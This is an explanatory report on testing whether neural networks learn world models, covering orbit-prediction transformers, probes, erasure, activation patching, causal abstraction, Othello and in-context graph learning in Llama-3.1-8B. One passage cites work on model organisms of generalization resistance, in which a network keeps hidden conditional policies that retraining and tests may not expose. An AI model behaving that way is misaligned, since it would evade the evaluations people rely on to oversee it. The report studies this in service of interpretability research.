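Their main experiment was about planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's explanation.

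They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Given a sequence of positions, the network predicted the next one. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999).

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state, and retrained a copy of the network on each. Because the answers were now continuous numbers, they measured how closely two inputs x and x′ went together by

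I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))²

Here m(x) is a retrained network's answer for x, and the average is over the tasks. The researchers compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. If it had extrapolated from Newton's state, pairs of inputs with similar answers from the oracle would also have had similar answers from the network.

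They then retrained the network to predict the force itself. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the predictions elsewhere were poor. For a larger test, they retrained the network on the size of the force in about 9,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fit the network's predictions. They ran the search on five samples of test points, which they call galaxies.

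| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in every sample, so the examples were enough for a learner that started from the right variables.

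Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network doesn't extrapolate by Newton's law. All five samples came from the same retrained network, and a formula search always returns some formula, so it could return a different one for each sample even if the network's predictions all followed one complicated rule with no short formula.

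A network can also fail this test even if it has the relevant knowledge. The researchers gave three leading language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. Their training text contained plenty of physics, so they probably knew the law but didn't connect the numbers with it.

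*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that retraining a network in this way can corrupt the physics it has already learned. A poor result therefore shows only that the retrained network didn't extend the new task as the proposed state would suggest. A good result would be stronger evidence, because a network is unlikely to extrapolate correctly across many different tasks by accident.

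### Ellipses or forces?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the missing law to the network's design. They changed three things.

They started with how the network receives positions. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers, which were random before training. The lists for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at first than those for distant bins. In the trained network, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these numbers had an R² of only 0.86. Errors in position make the force difficult to calculate, because the force depends on distance.

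Using fewer bins helps. In simpler experiments with waves, 1 − R² was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same R². Liu and colleagues preferred to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates directly.

When a network forecasts an orbit step by step, each forecast becomes an input to the next, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better than plain coordinates. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions while training the network, so that it learned to handle imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

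The researchers tested for the force with probes, small models trained to read a chosen quantity off a network's activations. They still couldn't read the force clearly until they also shortened the context, the number of past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

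The reason for choosing two positions comes from Newton's equation. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Acceleration is force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that forecasts well from two positions has to calculate something close to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

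The ellipse is closer to what this report calls a latent factor, a few unobserved quantities that account for all the positions. The force is part of the mechanism that produces each position from the previous ones. Both capture much more than a direct correlation, so a tester who looked only for forces would underestimate the long-context network. That network also made the better long-range forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

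Changing a planet's orbit partway through its history could distinguish the two networks by their behaviour. If a passing star knocked the planet into a new orbit, a network using only the last two positions could adjust once both came from the new orbit, while one that fitted a single ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't test this.

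### Data or design?

The two context lengths led to different internal quantities from the same kind of orbit data, so the data alone can't explain the missing force. But the data also allowed both solutions. Liu's *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* makes this point and suggests three remedies. The first is differential programming, which starts from a system of explicit rules and makes it more like a neural network. The second is to change the network's design, for example by encouraging parts of it to concentrate on recent positions. The third is to add tasks such as predicting chaotic motion, where continuing an ellipse would fail.

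Other results are also mixed. On the lattice, the LSTM scored much better than the transformer trained on the same data. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang et al., 2025) also finds that whether a network recovers the underlying variables depends on its architecture. In the taxi study, a transformer trained on near-shortest routes found 24% of the distinguishing continuations, while one of the same size trained on random routes found 100%. There were also more random routes, so their variety may not explain the whole difference.

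Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up, with one planet and one time-step length, and didn't retrain their networks to predict forces from a few examples. The reply therefore doesn't show that the original network would have passed the retraining test with a better design. A network can contain a quantity that a probe can read and still not use it for a new task.

### Unnatural inputs and mixed strategies

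All five tests use inputs or tasks that the tester constructs, and some of these are very unlike the training data. In a clinic record with A = 2 and B = −2, the two symptoms conflict strongly, but readings that far apart would occur in only about one patient in 400,000. If the network makes a strange forecast for such a patient, the tester learns little about how it handles ordinary ones. Milder conflicts, such as A = 1 and B = 0, are common in the records but produce smaller differences, so the tester needs more cases.

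Changing one cue can also change others. If the clinic's records were written notes, rewriting a note to describe worse pain might also make it longer or more urgent in tone, and the forecast might change because of the length or tone instead of the pain. The tester can rewrite other notes to be equally long and urgent without changing the pain, then compare the two effects. This comparison accounts only for side effects the tester has thought of.

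Mixed strategies are the hardest problem. A clinic network could estimate severity properly whenever a record mentions the familiar drug and use the direct rule otherwise. It would then pass every test that used that drug. If the clinic switched to a new drug with the same effect, and the network's input described that effect, the network would still forecast −0.78 for A = −2 and B = 0, although sick leave would stay at 0.

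Retraining may not expose such a mixture. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes how training may change which of several conditional policies a language model expresses, without changing the policies. The retrained clinic network might use its severity estimate for the new task and still use the direct rule for sick leave.

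## Telling them apart from inside the network

Two networks can make the same forecasts but calculate them differently, and their activations may reveal the difference. For example, the clinic forecasts sick leave and return visits from inflammation (A) and pain (B). A shared-estimate network calculates H = 0.49A + 0.49B once, then forecasts sick leave as 0.8H and return visits as 0.6H. A two-rule network calculates each forecast directly from A and B. Their forecasts match for every patient, but only the shared-estimate network calculates a value, H, that could serve as a latent factor.

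### Reading a quantity off the activations

The easiest method is to train a probe. To train one for severity, the clinic takes patients whose severity a laboratory has measured, runs their records through the network, and fits a formula that predicts severity from the activations. It then tests the formula on other patients.

In the shared-estimate network, a probe can copy H, which accounts for 78% of the variance in severity (an R² of 0.78). The probe also scores 0.78 on the two-rule network, because each of that network's sums is a multiple of H. It scores 0.78 on the raw readings too, without any network, because a linear formula can add inflammation and pain itself. So the clinic learns from the score only that severity can be estimated from the symptoms, which it already knew.

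Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much of the work a probe does itself. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe that gets 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones is powerful enough to have memorised most of its answers. One that gets 96% and 70% is better evidence about the network, despite its slightly lower score. (These percentages are invented.)

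A control task doesn't measure how much the input gives away. For this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the whole input. The useful number is then

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

To test whether the activations combine both symptoms, the clinic can compare a probe's R² with a floor of 0.64, the R² from inflammation alone, and a ceiling of 0.78. A probe that scores 0.70 is 43% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

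Some published probes do little better than a classifier that sees only the text. One set predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but Garg got 92% to 98% with a classifier that only counted short sequences in the text of the conversations. Other probes did much better than text alone. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, scored 97% on Spanish–English translations, where a text-only classifier was at chance.

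The ceiling also matters when conditions change, because a lower probe score doesn't always mean that a network has stopped representing a latent factor. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects differ between studies. This quantity is the latent factor, and the transformers never received it. On new data with noisier studies, they still recovered about 85% of what could be inferred about it from the data. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40.

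### An Othello board in the activations

The best-known probing study uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights.

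A nonlinear probe can do a lot of calculation, so the probe may have worked out the board itself. Nanda and colleagues answered this worry later in 2023 with linear probes, which worked well once the team labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Because the rules are the same for both players, a network that uses these labels needs only one set of calculations, but a black disc then switches between "mine" and "yours" after every turn.

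Garg calculated a baseline for these probes by guessing each disc's colour from which player had placed it, ignoring all later changes of colour. This guess is right for 80% of squares. A linear probe for black and white gets only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of the board. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" gets 99% against a baseline of 81%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The original claim therefore still holds, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the follow-up study.

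To get evidence that didn't depend on probes, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's. They report up to 99% accuracy and call this considerably stronger evidence for an internal board. The result suggests that different models arrange the moves in similar ways. But models trained on the same games could also share statistics about which moves go together, and similarity between two models doesn't show what either one uses to choose a move. When trained on all the artificial games, every model made an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but they failed in 3% to 6% of cases when asked for two moves in a row.

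Even a perfect probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe reads. The clinic's network might carry the patient's age in an activation that neither forecast uses, and a probe would still read it without error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem that probes detect correlations in the activations, not causal variables. To find out whether the network uses the age, a researcher has to change the activation and check whether the forecasts change.

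### Taking a quantity out

Erasure removes a quantity from the activations and checks whether the output changes. In the simplest version, a linear probe supplies a direction w (a list of numbers of length 1), and the researcher subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

The researcher then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the process until no linear probe can read the quantity.

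Erasing age from the clinic's network changes neither forecast, so the network wasn't using age, at least in the form the probe could read. Erasing severity from the shared-estimate network sets H to 0 for everyone, which raises the error variance for sick leave from 0.50 to 1.

But erasing severity does the same damage to the two-rule network. If its early activations hold inflammation and pain separately, the probe's direction is their sum. Removing that sum leaves only their difference, which neither rule can use, so both forecasts become 0. The damage proves that the forecasts depended on something along that direction, but not that the network had combined the symptoms into an estimate before the researcher's probe did.

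Erasure is more useful for checking whether a network relies on a cue it shouldn't. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

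They first split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites them as an error term plus a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then estimated how much the classifier's answer would change if they set each feature to 0. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they multiplied each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to it, using an average of several slopes where a single one was too crude. This left 67 important features. They looked at the text that most activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the job, such as features that promoted female-associated words.

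The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

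The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender. Removing the chosen features almost ended this, while removing random ones had no effect, so the reliance on gender came from the chosen features. Retraining the classifier, again on only male professors and female nurses, didn't bring the bias back, because the classifier no longer had access to those features.

Marks and colleagues chose the features without using any biography that separated gender from profession, which makes the result impressive. But the method depended on people recognising the irrelevant features, which is easier for gender than for a camera setting or a JPEG trace. Removing features can also discard useful information. On the larger model Gemma-2-2B, removal raised accuracy on profession from 67.7% to only 76.0%, and retraining then raised it to 95.0%.

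### Swapping in another patient's estimate

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different run. This gives a more precise test than erasure, because the researcher can predict a particular new output and not just some damage. Marks and colleagues write the effect of replacing activation a with the value a′ as

effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where x is the original input and m is the output of interest. The do() has the same meaning as for the drug, except that here the researcher intervenes on the network and not on a patient.

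One patient has A = 2 and B = 1. In the shared-estimate network, H is 0.488 × 3 = 1.46, and predicted sick leave is 0.8 × 1.46 = 1.17. A second patient has A = −1 and B = 0, so H is −0.49. The clinic then runs the first patient's record again but replaces H with −0.49. Predicted sick leave becomes 0.8 × −0.49 = −0.39, an effect of −1.56, or about six days.

If severity is the shared factor, the forecast of return visits must change too. It should fall from 0.6 × 1.46 = 0.88 to 0.6 × −0.49 = −0.29. In the two-rule network, replacing the sum that produces the sick leave forecast also changes that forecast to −0.39, but the forecast of return visits stays at 0.88. The clinic can therefore use this replacement to tell the networks apart, which it could not do with ordinary patient records.

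Patching also helps with mixed strategies. Suppose a network takes half its sick leave forecast from the severity estimate and half from the direct rule. Replacing the estimate changes only its own half, so the forecast falls to 0.5 × −0.39 + 0.5 × 1.17 = 0.39. This is halfway between the original forecast and the one expected if everything went through the estimate, which reveals the mixture and its proportions. (The calculation is this simple only when the two halves add.)

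The clinic can compare all three accounts when the pain reading is missing. Suppose the network is given only A = 2 and must predict both pain and sick leave. Every account gives 1.28 for both. A network with direct rules calculates 0.64A twice. A network with the first doctor's graph predicts pain first, then uses that prediction to predict sick leave. A network with the latent factor estimates severity as 0.8A = 1.6 and multiplies it by 0.8 for each prediction. The clinic now replaces activations with those from a patient with A = −1, whose predicted pain is −0.64 and whose estimated severity is −0.8.

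| How the network works | Sick leave after replacing predicted pain | Sick leave after replacing estimated severity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rules | 1.28 | No such estimate |
| Causal graph | 0.53 | No such estimate |
| Latent factor | 1.28 | −0.64 |

In the graph network, inflammation still contributes 0.39 × 2 = 0.78, and the replacement pain value contributes 0.39 × −0.64 = −0.25. In the factor network, predicted pain is at the end of one branch, so changing it doesn't affect the sick leave forecast, while changing severity changes both forecasts.

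Researchers can also write their own value into the activations, as Mohammadpour and Franke did with the belief about a common cause. In the Othello work, Li and colleagues edited the network's internal board. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even though the moves it had received led to a different board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction for "mine" or "yours". These results are much better evidence than any probe score, and they support the two-step account summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves.

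In Othello, editing one square can change the legality of several moves, so *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) compares the network's predictions after an edit with all the legal moves on the target board. This serves the same purpose as checking that return visits change along with sick leave.

Othello networks differ in how well they represent the board. The usual one is trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability this network gives to illegal moves stays low on average, but reaches 7.1% by move 58. The paper also cites Vafa and colleagues, who found that a network trained on championship games was much less consistent. It accepted a next move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. Championship players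 avoid most legal moves, so common sequences may have been easier for that network to learn than the state of the board.

Even in the network trained on random games, many special-purpose rules may produce the internal representation of the board. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found a neuron that fires after a particular kind of capture and updates the colour of the captured discs. So a network can use a shared latent state for its forecasts but calculate that state with something closer to a collection of direct rules.

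### Matching a whole model

A successful patch supports a claim about one activation. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, which requires the network and a whole simple model of it to respond in the same way to matching interventions. The Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get S, then adds the third to S.

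For the input 1, 3, 5, the simple model has S = 4 and gives 9. For the input 4, 5, 6, it has S = 9 and gives 15. If S from the second input replaces S in the first, the simple model gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, using the activation that might hold S. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis. An output of 9 would suggest that the activation has no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that it contains all three numbers.

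The general condition needs two translations. One, written τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the simple model. The other, written ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, give the condition for models with chance in them, which amounts to

τ(network after i) = simple model after ω(i), for every allowed intervention i

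The researcher must get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and carry it out on the simple model. If chance is involved, both procedures must give the same probabilities.

In the clinic example, τ takes estimated severity from H, and ω maps "set H to −0.49" to "set estimated severity to −0.49". Both routes give −0.39 for sick leave and −0.29 for return visits. The full condition requires the two routes to match for every other value of H too, and for every other intervention in the chosen set, such as changing the inflammation reading.

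Real networks rarely match the simple model exactly, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. According to the Stanford AI Lab, a network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score below 100% on this measure. For example, the clinic's two-rule network makes correct forecasts before any swap, but if the clinic swaps one of the network's sums to test whether it is the shared estimate, one of the two forecasts will be wrong.

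Finding the activations that match a variable in the simple model is hard. The variable might match one activation, part of one, or a combination of hundreds, so the number of possible matches is enormous. Researchers often use probes to choose candidates, then test them by patching. If they can retrain the network, they can also train it to match the simple model by swapping activations between inputs and using the simple model's answers as the targets.

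### Looking without a hypothesis

All these tests need someone to propose a simple model first. That is easy for addition and hard for, say, a network that predicts how proteins fold. Saulus and colleagues try to infer the simple model from the activations.

Their method assumes that many activations affect many others through a few factors. Suppose 50 symptoms affect 50 outcomes only through severity. A diagram without severity would need 2,500 arrows (50 × 50), while one with severity needs 100 (50 + 50). The method looks for a small set of factors that explains the larger pattern of arrows. Saulus and colleagues prove that if the factors are the true ones, they form a causal abstraction of the original variables.

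Several sets of factors could explain the same arrows unless further conditions hold. The proof that only one set does requires every factor to have two "anchors": a variable that feeds into that factor alone and a variable that only that factor affects. Even then, the method doesn't fully determine a factor's values. If the factors are weighted sums of the activations, it can find severity up to a change of units and zero point, but in general it could return any one-to-one recoding of severity.

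On artificial data with known factors and at least one linear set of mechanisms, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Deliberately scrambled factors scored between about 0.6 and 0.7 in the trials that included them, so the method finds the individual factors better than chance, but not reliably.

Another test of the method used five small networks trained to tell whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. From 96 activations per network, the method extracted three factors, which scored 0.72 on average for dependence on concepts like these and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the score for divisibility by 3, the harder half of the task, was only 0.32.

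A low score could mean the method failed or the networks found another way to solve the problem, perhaps one that works only up to a million. To tell which, a researcher would have to change the factors and see whether the answers change as predicted. Saulus and colleagues leave such experiments to future work. Their theory assumes the researcher knows how many factors to look for.

Any method of this kind has to make an assumption because, as *Causal Differentiating Concepts* by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues points out, an unrestricted search has infinitely many correct solutions. They assume that changing a single concept is sometimes enough to change the model's behaviour. In their example, a language model judges from a biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. Occupation decides the answer for lawyers and painters, but for accountants the answer also depends on gender. Comparing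 such groups can separate gender from occupation without labels for either. Their guarantee no longer applies if a behaviour changes only when two concepts change together.

### Objections to a successful match

Sutter and colleagues raised the most general objection in 2025. If the translation between network and simple model can be arbitrarily flexible, a researcher can match almost any simple model to almost any network.

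In the two-rule network, for example, the early activations hold inflammation and pain separately, but a translation can express them as an estimate, 0.49(A + B), and a difference, A − B. The patient with A = 2 and B = 1 has an estimate of 1.46 and a difference of 1. If the clinic swaps in the estimate of −0.49 and translates back, the activations become A = 0 and B = −1. The two rules then give −0.39 for sick leave and −0.29 for return visits, the same as in the shared-estimate network.

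This translation only adds and subtracts. A more flexible one could itself discount inflammation for patients who took the drug, and researchers would wrongly attribute that step to the network. They can limit the translation before the test, for example to single activations, in which case the two-rule network fails. They can also try the same kind of translation on a network with random weights, which serves the same purpose as a control task for a probe. If it matches that network equally well, the match is not evidence of what the trained network computes.

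However, a simple translation can miss a quantity that the network holds in another form, as happened in Othello when linear probes looked for black and white pieces. A good match under a strict limit is therefore strong evidence, but a failed match may be due to the limit.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) objected that several circuits, or parts of a network, can explain one behaviour. Suppose the clinic's network holds two copies of the severity estimate and multiplies whichever is further from 0 by 0.8. Either copy alone reproduces every forecast, so two researchers could each find a complete explanation but disagree about where the network holds the estimate. Erasing only one copy would not change the forecasts, so each researcher might conclude that the other's copy was useless.

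*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that in networks that had learned more than one version of Othello, a probe trained on one version could edit the board in another almost as well as that version's own probe. This was true even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the researcher has found the one direction the network uses.

Sometimes a method finds two circuits because the model has two mechanisms. Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M predicts the word "to" in two distinct ways, one triggered by words that often come before it and the other by the object of a verb. Whether a unique explanation is needed also depends on its purpose. For the profession classifier, removing the features worked, and that was enough. Uniqueness matters more for a forecast about new conditions, because two circuits that give the same output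 on every tested input may differ on the next one.

A further objection is that patching can put a network into states that never occur naturally. No patient has A = 2, B = 1 and H = −0.49. Suppose the network's forecast were

sick leave = 0.8H + 0.8(H − 0.49A − 0.49B)

The second term is 0 for every real patient, so nobody would notice it. The patch changes it to −1.56, which makes the forecast −1.95 instead of −0.39. The clinic would overestimate how strongly severity affects the forecast because the patch activated a term that is normally 0.

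Swapping in a value from another real input ensures that the activation is one the network produces, unlike setting it to 0 or adding a large multiple of a direction. The combination with the other activations may still be new. A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing pairs of inputs that differ very little, and can check whether the effect shrinks in proportion to the difference. This check would not help in the example, because the extra term shrinks at the same rate. Comparing the patched forecast with the forecast of −0.39 for a real patient who has H = −0.49 would reveal the extra term.

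### From the network to the patients

If the clinic's network passes all these tests, the clinic has shown that H causes both forecasts within the model. It still doesn't know whether H corresponds to a cause of sick leave.

Patching H would change the forecasts by the same amounts even if the first doctor is right and H is only a convenient sum of two causes, because the patch never involves a patient. Similarly, the gender features controlled the profession classifier's answers, although being a woman does not make someone a nurse.

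Othello is unusual because the moves and the rules determine the board. Researchers can compare the board represented in the network with the true one after any sequence of moves, including sequences that no player would choose. The clinic could compare H with laboratory measurements of severity, and if the second doctor is right, the two would correlate at 0.88. But that correlation is high because both H and severity correlate with the symptoms, and it may not last.

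In the hidden-infection case, the drug that lowers everyone's inflammation would also lower H, even though the infections would be as severe as before. Patching would still show that H controls the forecast, but the network would wrongly predict a drop in sick leave.

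## A disputed case: does Llama infer a graph or copy word pairs?

Researchers disagree about how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta with 32 layers, solves a simple word puzzle. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. Starting at one word, they moved repeatedly to a random neighbour (up, down, left or right) and gave the model only the list of words visited. After about 1,000 words, the model gives the current word's neighbours a combined probability of roughly 90% when predicting the next word. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would give them 19%, because a word has three neighbours on average.

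Of the three kinds of explanation, the grid is closest to a latent factor, because it is a hidden structure that accounts for which words appear together. It is not a causal graph, since a link between "apple" and "bird" means only that either word can follow the other. The rival explanation is a direct correlation, in which the model predicts "bird" after "apple" because "bird" followed "apple" earlier. Copying an earlier pair always gives a valid answer, because any two consecutive words in the walk are neighbours on the grid.

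### A grid in the activations

Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each word and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The 16 averages formed the grid when plotted along the first two directions. They also added up the squared distances between neighbouring words' activations, a measure called Dirichlet energy. This sum fell as the text grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They concluded that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict.

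They considered copying too. If each word is equally likely at every step, the chance that a given one of n words has appeared in a text of length l is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

With 25 words, this reaches 87% after 50 steps. Llama's accuracy didn't follow that curve or a similar one that required two appearances. But this rules out only a perfect copier that needs one or two examples, since a less efficient copier would also improve slowly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with smaller models and uses its copying curves more cautiously, to mark when copying becomes possible.

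### Heads that copy

An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier positions to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a circuit made of two kinds of head. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each position. An induction head then attends to the positions right after earlier appearances of the current word and copies the words there.

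*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that this circuit is enough to explain Llama's performance. Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each pattern on a repeated random sequence, then set the highest-ranked heads' outputs to zero.

| Heads removed | Probability on valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
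| 32 random heads | about 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% |

Removing the previous-token heads also disrupted the grid in the activations. This result fits both explanations, because a model that inferred the grid would also need information about which word came before which.

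Removing the induction heads is more informative. When Arditi removed the top 32, the grid pattern survived but accuracy fell by more than half, so the grid pattern alone can't explain how the model names neighbours. The result doesn't prove that copying explains all of the accuracy, since accuracy stayed above chance and still rose with more text. The remaining accuracy could come from the grid or from weaker induction heads that Arditi left in place.

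Arditi also explained how copying could produce the grid pattern as a by-product. In a simulation, Arditi gave each word a random vector of 4,096 numbers, then added the average of its neighbours' vectors to it. The grid appeared after a single round of this mixing.

The arithmetic is simplest for words arranged in a ring, where each word has two neighbours. Suppose the original vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, as long random vectors nearly are. The squared distance between any two words is then 2. After mixing, it is 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart, and 3 for all other pairs. Previous-token heads do something similar in the model, because the preceding word in a walk is always a neighbour.

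The simulation shows that looking one word back can produce the grid pattern, so the pattern is not evidence of anything more elaborate. The simulation is less convincing as a full account of Llama. Llama's attention heads transform what they copy, and they are active from the start of the text, even though the grid becomes clear only after many words. Arditi acknowledges both gaps.

### By-product or mechanism?

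If the grid pattern were only a by-product, removing it should not hurt the model's predictions. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), replicated the pattern, found it with other graph shapes too, and then removed three directions that contained most of it. The probability the model assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 copying heads reduced the probability to 28%, and removing the three directions as well lowered it to 20%, almost to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads help.

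This shows that those directions matter, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses a grid. Three random directions out of 4,096 carry very little information, while the three chosen directions best distinguish the 16 words. Induction heads must distinguish the words to find where the current word appeared earlier, so losing these directions could damage copying as well. A fairer control would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but don't follow the grid.

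Park and colleagues had run a preliminary intervention with a similar weakness. They shifted the last word's activation along the first two principal components to another word's place on the grid. The model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new place in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the shift. But the shift makes the activation resemble that of the other word, so an induction head might be retrieving the other word's successors.

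### A grid and a ring in the same text

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, a preprint from May, gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of walks from a 4 × 4 grid and a ring of 16 words. The text came in segments of 100 words, and they varied the share that came from the ring. They fitted the model's accuracy on each layout with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = p₀ + (q − p₀) × σ(b + γn^(1−α))

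Here p₀ and q are the accuracies before and after learning, n is the number of words from that layout, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The numbers γ and α control how quickly evidence accumulates, and b is the model's initial bias for or against the layout. They assumed that this bias depends on complexity:

b = b₀ − λC

C is the number of bits needed to list the layout's links, which is 24 × 4 = 96 for the grid and 16 × 4 = 64 for the ring. The fitted penalty λ was positive, so the model started with a stronger bias against the grid than against the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying heads would give a λ near 0, because they collect word pairs the same way regardless of layout.

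The penalty doesn't rule out copying. With only two layouts, λ is the difference between two initial biases divided by 32, so anything that delays learning of the grid could make λ positive. Copying could cause such a delay, because in texts of equal length each linked pair appears only two-thirds as often on the grid as on the ring. A model that copies pairs but needs to see each one several times would therefore learn the ring sooner. In the fit for the shared vocabulary, b₀ also reached the limit the researchers had set, which makes that λ unreliable.

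They also found that when the ring's share was larger, the model needed a longer text to learn the grid. Both explanations predict this, because a larger share of ring segments leaves fewer grid segments in a text of the same length.

When half of the text came from a grid and half from a ring, with the same 16 words in both, principal component analysis recovered the two layouts in separate sets of directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have blended the layouts into one. The result does exclude a single blended layout, but copying might still leave traces of both by mixing each word with its neighbours from each. Principal components are always at right angles, so finding the layouts in separate directions doesn't by itself rule out copying. Arditi's simulation could test whether copying gives the same result on the mixed walks.

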